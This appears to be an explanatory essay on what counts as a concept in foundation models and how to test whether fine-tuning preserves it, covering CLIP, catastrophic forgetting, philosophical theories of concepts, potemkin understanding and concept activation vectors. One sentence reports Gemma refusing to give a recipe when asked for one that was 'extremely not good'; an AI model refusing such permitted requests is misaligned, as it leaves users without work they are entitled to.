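# What counts as a concept in a foundation model, and how finely to test whether it is kept

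## Foundation models, fine-tuning and the question of what is kept

A foundation model is a neural network that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind; others work on images, or on images and text together. Developers call the first and most expensive round of training pre-training. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller and narrower dataset to make it better at one job or to bring it up to date.

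Researchers commonly say that pre-training gives a model thousands of concepts, which fine-tuning can preserve or destroy. Anyone who has to approve an updated model would want to know which has happened, but nobody has settled what a concept in such a model is. For now, the word can mean anything people say a model recognises as one kind, property or relation across many inputs, such as beagles, stripes, or one thing resting on top of another.

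A neural network computes in layers. An image enters as a grid of pixel values, the first layer turns those values into other numbers, and each later layer works on the output of the one before it. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an input is its representation of that input. Researchers often treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space where similar inputs should lie near each other. What each layer computes depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. To train the network, developers run examples through it, score the output with a measure of error called the loss, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from the pre-trained weights and usually changes all of them. The procedure does not protect weights that older abilities depend on unless someone adds a safeguard.

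Developers could avoid much of this risk by retraining from scratch on the old and new data together. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) report in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that companies do so periodically despite the expense. Retraining the largest models has become prohibitively expensive, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning an existing model as common practice for that reason. It warns that the damage can affect a model's reasoning and safety behaviour as well as its accuracy on particular tasks.

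### How CLIP matches images with text

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues posed the question about concepts in its present form in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023). They worked mainly with CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is a good running example because it is simple enough to explain in full.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. The training data were 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every picture's vector and every text's vector, about a billion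 combinations. Cosine similarity is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Minimizing the loss raises the similarity of the 32,768 true pairs and lowers that of all the other combinations. After enough steps, the vectors for a photograph of a beagle and the words "a photo of a beagle" point in roughly the same direction.

That is all a user needs to classify pictures without further training. To sort dog photographs by breed, the user writes one sentence per breed, lets the text encoder compute a vector for each, and assigns every photograph to the sentence whose vector is most similar to its own. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no example pictures. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, CLIP got 76.2% right, matching the original ResNet-50, an older classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

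The wording of the sentences matters. "Boxer" can mean a breed of dog or a kind of athlete, and Radford and colleagues found that adding "a type of pet" to the sentence helped. A zero-shot error may therefore come from an ambiguous class name rather than from the image encoder.

A linear probe tests an image encoder without relying on the names of the classes. The researcher leaves the encoder unchanged, collects its representations of some labelled pictures, and trains a simple linear classifier to tell the classes apart. If the representations were labelled dots on a sheet of paper, some for beagles and some for boxers, the probe would be the straight line that best separates the two groups. Zero-shot classification also draws a straight line, but places it using only the two names. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so the line is actually a flat boundary in a much larger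 space. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 percentage points below that of a linear classifier trained on all the labelled examples. A linear probe can therefore recover a good deal of information from CLIP's representations that zero-shot classification misses.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The worry that new training ruins old abilities predates foundation models by decades. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment that made the problem famous. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums that involve the number one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9. Once the network got them all right, they trained it on the corresponding sums with the number two. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by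 the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic because people who learn new material forget the old much more gradually.

A network forgets earlier tasks because it stores everything in the same weights. Training on a new task moves the weights towards values that suit that task, and those values are unlikely to suit the old one. Researchers had expected some interference, but Hinton and colleagues wrongly guessed in 1986 that the many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network which forgets one task while learning another can learn both if the examples are mixed together, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting.

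Forgetting was easy to measure in the arithmetic experiment because the old task consisted of 17 questions with known answers, and the experimenters could ask all 17 again. The same approach carried over to image classifiers. If a network trained on ImageNet is then trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, one can run the ImageNet test before and after the second training and compare the results. The labelled dataset is also a list of everything the network was supposed to be able to do.

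Even in early work on forgetting, a failed test did not necessarily mean that a network's memory had been erased. French describes how Hetherington and Seidenberg measured the time a network needed to relearn its old material. They found that a network that seemed to have lost everything could often recover it very quickly.

A foundation model comes with no such list. CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures with captions, which mention only some of what each picture shows. The closest thing to a list is the set of 500,000 search queries that Radford and colleagues used to gather the pairs. They started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, then added common two-word phrases, the titles of frequently searched articles and the entries of WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. But the trained model may not recognise everything the team searched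 for, and it may well recognise things, such as a type of lighting, that nobody thought to include.

Outsiders often cannot inspect a model's training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The data can be unavailable even when a model's weights are public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases with open weights and found that none included the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. There are exceptions outside that sample, including a Swiss public consortium that has published its model's weights, data and training code. Even with all the data published, an evaluator would still need someone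 to turn a huge amount of mostly unlabelled material into questions with answers.

Specialists agree that they lack a good method for testing what a model has kept. In October 2025, 23 researchers met at a seminar on continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one thing after another without damaging what it has already learned. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, reports their conclusions. Retesting a foundation model on everything it could do before is often infeasible, because broad benchmarks are very expensive to run and still cover its abilities only sparsely. Evaluation can easily cost more than fine-tuning. Joost van de Weijer, a participant, reported that image-generating models forget even after updates that need only small changes to the weights, and that they can lose any part of what they have learned. If this is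 true of foundation models more widely, evaluators can't test only the abilities related to the new task.

### What a good score on satellite images leaves out

Suppose a team wants CLIP to sort satellite pictures into types of landscape. Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP quite weak on satellite images, so the team has a good reason to fine-tune it. The team uses EuroSAT, a dataset with ten types of landscape and 19,600 training pictures. Accuracy on EuroSAT rises, probably to above 98%, as it did with every fine-tuning method Mukhoti and colleagues tried. They call this kind of figure "conventionally the primary evaluation criterion" for a fine-tuning method, so the team may well ship the model without further tests.

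Nobody on the team has checked whether the model can still tell woven cloth from knitted, a stop sign from a speed limit sign, or a beagle from a boxer. None of these appears in EuroSAT, so the fine-tuning did not train the model to keep these distinctions. This is a real concern, because Mukhoti and colleagues ran linear probes on other datasets and found that accuracy had dropped on most of them.

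Checking more datasets is clearly better than checking one, but the team ought to test more finely than overall accuracy on each dataset allows. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 pictures spread evenly over 1,000 classes. If a model could no longer recognise beagles but kept everything else, its accuracy would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which most people would put down to noise. A larger drop is no easier to interpret, because a model could lose two points by forgetting twenty classes completely or by getting slightly worse at all thousand. A dataset also tests only what its makers put in it. For example, the usual traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes and covers only German signs.

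Mukhoti and colleagues use the term "concept forgetting" for a fine-tuned model's loss of the ability to recognise concepts outside the new task. They say it is very similar to catastrophic forgetting, and give it a separate name mostly because it has to be measured differently. Nobody can establish everything a foundation model knew before fine-tuning, so one has to pick a smaller domain and probe that. They picked datasets. At the end of the paper, they write that the field still needs to work out what a "concept" fundamentally is, and at what granularity to study it in foundation models, if it is to understand concept forgetting "beyond just performing task-based performance evaluation on a downstream dataset".

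Whether an update preserved what a model learned depends on which concept is tested. An updated model might still separate dogs from cats perfectly but now mix up beagles and boxers. If the concept in question is *dog*, the update preserved it, but if it is *beagle*, the update damaged it. No further experiment will decide between these two descriptions, because they agree on every output the model gives.

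How a concept is defined matters as much as how finely it is tested. An evaluator who defines a concept as an ability to give right answers will call it lost as soon as the answers go wrong, while one who defines it as a pattern inside the network may find it intact. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) stresses that a fall in a model's measured behaviour does not imply that the supporting information has gone from its representations. *Forgetting in Language Models*, by contrast, treats forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. That definition is workable and needs no account of concepts, but for the same reason an evaluator can't use it to identify which concepts have suffered.

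Later work has not closed the gap. *Proxy-FDA* (2025) adopts the term "concept forgetting", proposes a new way to prevent it, and tests the method by fine-tuning on ten classification tasks. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) argues that evaluation still largely equates forgetting with a drop in task accuracy. It uses patterns found inside the network as stand-ins for concepts, though whether those patterns count as concepts is disputed.

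An evaluator therefore has to define what counts as a concept, then decide how finely to test and list the concepts to test, all before anyone looks at the updated model. The next step is to measure whether each concept is still there. If one seems to be gone, the evaluator has to find out whether it is really lost or only harder to detect, and if it seems to have survived, whether the model still uses it. The last step is to decide how strong a conclusion the evidence supports.

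## Choosing a definition of a concept

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) notes that psychologists tend to use the word "concept" for something in the head, such as an image or a stereotype, while logicians tend to use it for sets of real and possible objects. Philosophers of mind have proposed several other definitions. An evaluator has to pick one, but doesn't have to settle the dispute. The definitions differ on what to examine and what result would count as a loss. The concept *bird* is a good test case for them because psychologists have used it so often.

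### Representations and abilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main views of what a concept is. The default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, which can recur in different thoughts. Someone who thinks that birds fly, and later that birds lay eggs, uses the same representation twice. A rival view holds that concepts are abilities, so that having the concept *cat* might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Other philosophers take concepts to be abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words. Fine-tuning can't destroy an abstract object, so an evaluator who holds this view has to ask whether the model still grasps the meaning of "bird", and can find out only by examining the model's representations and abilities.

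The philosopher Michael Dummett argued that representations explain nothing. If understanding the word "bird" means having a mental item that goes with it, something must give that item its significance, and adding another mental item only repeats the problem. One might as well explain the word's significance directly. Defenders of representations reply that abilities need explaining too. People can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, which makes sense if they recombine stored parts, and the abilities view offers little alternative explanation.

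The choice matters for neural networks because a network's behaviour may not match its internal representations. In Daniel Dennett's example, it may make sense to describe a chess computer as thinking it should get its queen out early, although its program contains no representation of that idea. An evaluator who searched the program for the idea would find nothing, even if an update had just changed how the machine plays. A network can also keep a representation that no longer shows in its behaviour, as presumably happened in the early networks that quickly relearned what they seemed to have lost.

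Anyone who adopts the abilities view has to list the abilities. For *bird*, the model might have to sort photographs, infer that a kiwi, being a bird, hatches from an egg, and point out the bird in a crowded picture. The model has kept the concept after an update if it still does these things about as well as before. An update can damage one ability and spare the others, so the evaluator also has to decide in advance how much damage counts as losing the concept.

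### Rules, labels and typical birds

According to the classical theory, a concept is a definition, meaning a list of conditions that every instance of the concept meets and nothing else does. The stock example is *bachelor*, defined as an unmarried man. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version. X is the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns each piece a 1 if it qualifies and a 0 if it doesn't. Only one function, written f*, is correct, and a model understands the concept if its own f matches f* on every piece of text in X.

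That tests whether a model's interpretation is correct. To test retention, an evaluator compares the model's f before the update with its f afterwards. A model that has always counted bats as birds and still does has kept its concept, even though the concept is wrong. Taken strictly, the definition allows no changes, because f becomes a different function if even one item is classified differently. The evaluator therefore has to say how many changes are tolerable, and on which items.

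Good definitions are rare, too. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and they still haven't agreed on a replacement. *Bird* is easier to define, since birds are the only living animals with feathers. But nobody has a comparable rule for *sarcasm*, which a chatbot may well need to recognise.

Image datasets mostly define concepts by class labels rather than rules. People label some pictures "bird", and the model has the concept to the extent that its answers match theirs. An evaluator can then measure retention by comparing accuracy on that class before and after the update. This takes little work, and Mukhoti and colleagues did something similar when they measured forgetting by accuracy on whole datasets. But a model can match the labels for the wrong reasons, for example by responding to branches and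 sky. The labels may also be too narrow for the concept. ImageNet has dozens of classes for particular kinds of bird but none called "bird", so an evaluator who wants to test *bird* on it has to pool them.

People judge some members of a category to be more typical than others, and they classify the typical ones faster. For example, they are quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is, though both meet any sensible definition equally well. Neither rules nor labels explain this finding, which changed the psychology of concepts. Psychologists have since proposed three kinds of stored knowledge to explain how people sort things, and fine-tuning could damage each differently.

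A prototype is a statistical summary of what members of a category are usually like. For birds, it might include flying, singing and being small. A penguin has just enough of the usual properties to count as a bird. A model with an intact prototype should recognise sparrows more readily than penguins, so a few errors on penguins are not evidence that the concept has been lost. A change in which birds the model recognises most readily would be better evidence, for example if it began to recognise ducks more readily than sparrows.

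Exemplars are memories of individual members of a category. Someone who relies on them decides whether a new animal is a bird by comparing it with particular birds they have seen. They can therefore lose part of the concept and keep the rest. If they forget the penguins they have seen, new penguins become hard to recognise, but sparrows remain as easy to recognise as before.

A theory, in the psychologists' sense, is a small body of causal knowledge about a category. Even children say that a dog remains a dog after surgery has made it look like a raccoon, because they assume that something hidden makes it a dog. To test a language model for this kind of knowledge, one could describe a sparrow that someone has dyed and fitted with a bat's wings, and ask what animal it is. A model that used to answer "a sparrow" and now answers "a bat" has lost part of its theory.

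Defining concepts as theories makes it hard for any concept to survive an update. If the content of a concept depends on its role in everything a person believes about the subject, then any change of belief changes the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that one person could hardly have the same concept from one time to another. Fine-tuning a language model will almost certainly change something it outputs about birds. If every such change produced a new concept, no concept would survive any update, and testing for retention would be pointless. An evaluator who defines concepts as theories therefore has to choose which core beliefs must stay the same for the concept to be kept, and let the rest vary.

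### Machery's case against the word "concept"

In *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (2010), the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that psychologists should stop looking for the right account of concepts. As cognitive scientists use the word, a concept of dogs is a body of information about dogs that people keep in long-term memory and use by default when they classify, reason or understand sentences about dogs. Machery argues that people typically have at least three such bodies of information about the same thing: a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory. These contain different sorts of knowledge, and different mental processes often use them. Machery concludes that the three have so little in common that psychologists would probably do better to drop the word "concept" and name each separately.

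Part of the evidence comes from studies of how people generalise. When people judge whether a property of one category extends to another, they often rely on similarity and typicality, as one would expect if they were using prototypes or exemplars. Tree experts, including landscapers and park maintenance staff, often reason about causal mechanisms instead. Machery also cites an experiment in which participants judged pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Between 20% and 80% accepted both, depending on the pair. Machery thinks they consulted a theory of tomatoes for one sentence and a prototype for the other. That is plausible, but the words "in a sense" encourage people to look for a reading that makes each sentence true.

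Many philosophers accept the variety but reject Machery's conclusion. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Doing Without Concepts*, a review of the book that the précis summarises, finds that the argument falls far short of establishing it. Other critics object that Machery's standard for a scientifically useful kind would rule out good kinds elsewhere in science. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws a milder lesson, reserving "concept" for the representation that refers to, say, birds and calling the information stored with it "conceptions".

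This milder view suits model updates well. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on reports about bird flu, and it now brings up disease whenever someone mentions ducks. The model's conceptions of birds have changed, but it would be odd to conclude that it no longer has the concept. Machery's argument is still useful, because it shows how little anyone learns from the statement "the model has kept *bird*". The evaluator should add whether this means typical birds, particular unusual ones or reasoning about birds. Psychology is less helpful for deciding when two minds share a concept. Machery doubts that psychologists need a criterion for this, but an evaluator who compares two versions of a model does need one.

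### The vehicle and the content

An evaluator who looks for concepts inside a model also needs philosophy's distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The vehicle is the internal component that represents something, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In an image classifier, the vehicle might be a single unit or, as researchers now more often assume, a direction in a layer's activation space. The content might be dog heads, or the property of having fur.

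AI researchers often blur the distinction between parts of a network and the things in the world they represent by calling both "features". *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from an influential 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues. The article describes features as connected by weights, which makes them parts of the network, but it also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are parts of dogs. A claim that fine-tuning preserved a model's features could therefore mean that certain activations are unchanged, or that the model still responds to the same things in the world.

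A concept's vehicle, the activity that carries it, can change without its content changing, and the reverse is also possible. Fine-tuning might move the activity that stands for birds to different units, and if the later layers adjust to the move, the model still represents birds. Comparing activations unit by unit would then wrongly indicate that the concept was lost. Or the old units might keep responding to birds as before but start responding to drones as well. In that case, the content has probably changed even though the vehicle is still in the same place.

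*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three tests for whether a model's activations represent something, such as birds. The activations must carry information about birds, the rest of the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent. If a toy kite sets off the same activations as a sparrow, the model has made a mistake if those activations stand for birds, but not if they stand for things in the sky. So nobody can count a model's errors about a concept without first deciding which concept it is.

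Researchers can't choose a definition of a concept by looking at the network alone. Williams and colleagues argue against the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without treating any one as the only real level. Similarly, the best way to divide a neural network depends on what researchers want to explain or control.

### Concepts without human names

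*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept, for neural networks, as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify in different contexts. The word "bank" isn't a concept in this sense, because it can mean a river bank or a financial institution, but *financial institution* is one if it stays reasonably stable wherever it occurs. *Bird* would qualify if a model used the same unit for photographs and drawings of birds and for sentences about them. The model would lose the concept if the unit disappeared or split into separate units that each worked in only one setting.

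The definition does not fix how large a unit should be, since *bird*, *small brown bird* and *bird on a branch* can all recur across contexts. It also doesn't require a concept to have a human name. Barez and colleagues treat only some concepts as understandable to people.

By contrast, many researchers who use concepts to explain a model's decisions want concepts that people can understand. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) reviews this field's papers from 2017 to July 2023 and describes a growing consensus that explanations should use understandable attributes instead of raw inputs such as pixels. Researchers prefer these explanations because they resemble the way people reason and help users notice when a model is biased.

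Even in this field, researchers mean quite different things by a concept. Poeta and colleagues distinguish four types, and they also use birds as their example:

| Type | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic concept | An attribute that people define in advance | A beak |
| Unsupervised concept basis | A cluster of similar samples that the network learns | Green birds |
| Prototype | A training sample, or part of one | The hooked beak in a picture of a parrot |
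| Textual concept | A piece of a written description of a class | "A bird with bright feathers" |

A prototype here comes from a particular picture, so it is closer to what psychologists call an exemplar. They use "prototype" for a summary of many birds. Prototypes and textual concepts occur only in models built to produce their own explanations, so an evaluator of an ordinary foundation model can use only symbolic concepts and clusters. After the model is updated, the evaluator can retest a symbolic concept such as a beak with the same labelled pictures. Clusters are harder to track because the evaluator has to run the clustering again and match the new clusters to the old ones. If the green birds no longer form a cluster, the reason may only be that the algorithm drew the boundaries differently.

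Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that familiar words will never be enough to understand AI. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that surprised the best human players. It may have recognised a general pattern on the board that no human had thought of, but nobody has yet identified such a pattern. The chess program AlphaZero provides better evidence. Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from it and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world title. This suggests that the concepts were real patterns and that people can learn a concept for which they have no word. AlphaZero only plays board games, though, so it can't show how common such concepts are in a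 foundation model.

Hewitt and colleagues also tried to name a language model's own concept. They had Google's Gemma write several responses to each of many instructions and score them for quality. Then they added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary, meaning roughly "good by Gemma's standards". They trained only the numbers that represent this word, so that a prompt containing it would lead Gemma to favour the responses it had scored highest. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely good in the new sense, but refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was extremely *not* good. Refusals were often the responses that Gemma scored lowest. On average, Gemma gave the "extremely good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

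That difference is small, and the quality of a response is a familiar idea, so the experiment is more useful as a warning about familiar words. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even the concepts people and models seem to share differ on close inspection. If they are right, a model's concept of *bird* may never have quite matched ours, and an evaluator should compare the updated model with its predecessor as well as with a human standard.

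Requiring concepts to be understandable makes sense in a report for people who have to act on it, because they can do little with the finding that an update preserved a unit nobody can describe. The requirement is much less convincing as part of the definition of a concept. If a model's good performance depends partly on patterns without names, fine-tuning can destroy those patterns too, and an evaluator who tests only what people can name may not notice the loss until something stops working.

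### When a correct definition is not enough

Asking a chatbot what a bird is may not show whether it can apply the concept, although a person who gives a good definition usually can. Mancoridis and colleagues call a small set of questions a keystone if only people who have understood the concept answer them all correctly. In their notation, any human interpretation that agrees with f* on the keystone agrees with f* everywhere. But models may misunderstand things in ways that people don't, in which case a model can pass the keystone while its f differs from f* elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages with impressive fronts and nothing behind them.

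They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, including *haiku*, *Pareto optimality* and *sunk cost fallacy*. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept by having it classify examples, write new ones under set constraints and edit texts so that they did or didn't fit. The models failed 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks. The reported failure rate for classification is 0.55, but on a scale where 1 means guessing, so the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

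In a further test, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then classify it separately. GPT-4o was inconsistent in about a third of cases, and o3-mini in fewer than 2%.

These results have two weaknesses. First, the argument depends on people being able to use what they can define, but the paper mainly offers examples of mistakes that no competent person would make, and it reports no error rate for people doing the same tasks. Many students can recite a definition they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone may need more than a definition, and they tried adding several classification questions to it. Models that passed this longer test did only modestly better on further questions. Second, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations ago, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Even among the models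 tested, the failure rate in writing ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL.

Whatever those percentages are, testing definition and use separately is worthwhile because fine-tuning could damage a model's ability to use a concept without changing the definition it gives. An evaluator who asked only for the definition would miss the change.

### One update under seven definitions

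Suppose an airport fine-tunes a model that handles both images and text, so that it can spot birds near the runways. On 1,000 pictures labelled "bird", the model gets 970 right both before and after fine-tuning. It now recognises birds in 20 pictures of distant gulls that it used to get wrong, but it answers that there is no bird in any of the 20 pictures of penguins and ostriches, all of which it used to get right. In writing, it still defines birds correctly and counts penguins among them, but when shown a photograph of a penguin, it no longer infers that the animal lays eggs. Inside the model, an evaluator finds a pattern of activity that still responds to photographs of birds, drawings of birds and the word "bird", but no longer to photographs of penguins and ostriches.

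| Definition | What the evaluator looks at | Has the model kept *bird*? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership rule | Whether each item is still on the same side of the line | No: 40 pictures have changed sides, half of them for the better |
| Class label | Accuracy on pictures labelled "bird" | Yes: 97% before and after |
| Ability | Sorting, inferring and applying | Partly: it fails on photographs of flightless birds |
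| Prototype | Whether typical birds are still the easiest | Yes |
| Exemplars | Which particular kinds it still recognises | Partly: penguins and ostriches have gone |
| Theory | Whether it calls a gull painted to look like a drone a bird | Yes, if it still does |
| Reusable unit | Whether one pattern still recurs in photographs, drawings and text | Yes, but it covers fewer birds |

The airport can probably live without penguins, while a zoo that wants the same model for its visitor guide can't.

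We still have to choose a definition when we look inside the model. If the internal pattern still represents birds, the model has the concept but makes mistakes about penguins. If the pattern now represents only flying birds, it responds correctly, and the model has replaced *bird* with a narrower concept. The model's written answers about penguins favour the first interpretation but don't prove it.

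### What each definition is good for

A membership rule works best where an accepted rule exists and borderline cases matter, as with verse forms, legal categories and terms in game theory. Class labels are useful for low-effort checks on a large scale. They can reveal a large loss, but an unchanged score is only weak evidence that nothing has been lost.

Prototypes matter most when a model has to fill in what the user left open. If someone asks an image generator for "a bird", the picture depends on what the model treats as a typical bird, and fine-tuning could change that without affecting the model's ability to recognise birds. Defining a concept by its exemplars leads the evaluator to test rare cases, which averages hide. Theories are the right thing to test when people use a model for explanation or advice, because it then has to reason about cases where appearances are misleading.

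The abilities view is the best place to start when deciding whether to release an updated model, because users depend on what the model can do. The evaluator should write down the tasks in advance and include some that require using the concept as well as some that require defining it. But ability tests alone can't show why a model fails. To find out whether a concept the model failed on is still represented inside it, or to look for a concept that has no name, the evaluator needs to treat concepts as reusable units and distinguish each unit's vehicle (the internal state that carries it) from its content (what it represents). The evaluator should report the verdicts on abilities and on units separately.

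## Finding a named concept inside a model

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model still represents a concept such as stripes or birds starts with only a word and doesn't know where in the model to look. The obvious approach is to collect examples of the concept and compare the model's activations on them with its activations on other inputs. Researchers have developed several methods from this idea, which differ in how they define the concept inside the model.

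### Concept activation vectors

Most of the later methods respond to Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). TCAV is meant to measure, for example, how much an image classifier's "zebra" prediction depends on stripes, even though nobody trained the classifier on a "striped" class.

The evaluator first collects positive examples, such as photographs of striped things, and negative examples, usually random photographs. Sometimes 30 pictures of a concept are enough. The evaluator runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear probe to tell them apart. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points towards the positive examples.

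Suppose a layer has only two units, with activations *a* and *b*. Two striped pictures give (4, 7) and (7, 3), and two plain ones give (0, 4) and (3, 0). The line that separates the striped pictures from the plain ones with the widest margin is 0.8*a* + 0.6*b* = 4.9, so the concept activation vector is (0.8, 0.6). Both striped pictures score 7.4 on 0.8*a* + 0.6*b*, and both plain ones score 2.4.

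The next step is to measure how the output responds to a small push along this vector. For a picture *x*, the sensitivity is

S(*x*) = ∇h(*x*) · v

where v is the concept activation vector, h is the model's score for "zebra", and the gradient ∇h lists how fast that score rises as each activation rises. Suppose that for one zebra photograph the score rises by 2 per unit of *a* and falls by 1 per unit of *b*. Then S = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0, and a push towards "striped" makes the model more confident that it's a zebra. For a second photograph with gradient (0.5, −1), S = −0.2, and the same push makes it less confident. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S. It ignores the size of S, so a class that depends very slightly on stripes in every picture gets the maximum score of 1.

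An evaluator can compare two numbers from this procedure before and after an update. The probe's accuracy on fresh examples measures how well the layer separates striped things from plain ones, and the TCAV score measures how often the output responds to the difference. It makes sense to test several layers, because Kim and colleagues found that accuracy for colours was high throughout a network, while accuracy for objects rose in the later layers.

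Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even two random sets, so a vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random negatives, and discard the concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test ruled out "dotted", which had seemed to matter for zebras in one layer of an image classifier.

They also tested the method where they knew the answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were right. They then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction, could tell whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. This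 is good evidence for TCAV, although a printed word and a cucumber are much easier to tell apart than a beagle and a boxer.

### How the examples change the concept

A linear classifier will use whatever separates the positive pictures from the negative ones, including features the evaluator did not intend. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three all showed pinstripes, presumably because CEOs wear suits and ties.

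The negative examples matter just as much. Suppose an evaluator uses beagles as positives and random photographs as negatives. Few random photographs contain a dog, so a classifier that only detects dogs will get nearly everything right. If an update then makes the model confuse beagles with boxers, *beagle* will still pass the test. With Kim and colleagues' relative concept activation vectors, the evaluator avoids this problem by training the classifier to distinguish one concept from related ones, such as stripes from dots and mesh, or beagles from boxers.

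Even with reasonable examples, the choice of dataset can change the result. Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues showed in 2023 that concept-based methods can explain the same model quite differently when given a different labelled dataset. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an older case involving word vectors, which represent single words. One set of vectors solved 75% of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" on early tests but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark.

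Sometimes a search for a concept fails because the labels are wrong, even though the pictures or texts are fine. Lee and colleagues describe a network that other researchers had trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes used its activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece, and were right only 62–75% of the time. Relabelling the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, raised accuracy to 99% in a middle layer. An evaluator who had tried only the colours would have concluded that the network represented the board poorly.

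The examples and their labels are effectively part of the concept's definition, so an evaluator should settle on them before the update and use the same ones on both models. Otherwise, a change in the result may come from the examples rather than from the update.

### Regions instead of directions

The vector method assumes that a flat boundary can separate the positives from the negatives. Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), argue that there is no reason to expect this, because the concept's labels play no part in the model's training. In their example, a classifier distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. If tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), a straight line can cut off any one corner of this square, so the model can name all four animals. But no straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows.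 A linear classifier for "striped" therefore gets at most three of the four groups right, even though the striped animals are well separated from the plain ones.

Crabbé and van der Schaar define the concept as a region, which can consist of several separate patches. They start with a function κ that is large for points close together and small for points far apart. The concept density at a point is its average closeness to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones:

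ρ(*h*) = average of κ(*h*, positives) − average of κ(*h*, negatives)

If κ is e to the power of minus the squared distance, the density in the example is about 0.48 at the tigers' and zebras' corners and −0.48 at the other two. In practice, they train a classifier with a curved boundary, using the same measure of closeness, and the region is wherever the classifier detects the concept. They report that, in models of handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, regions described where the concepts lay substantially more accurately than vectors did.

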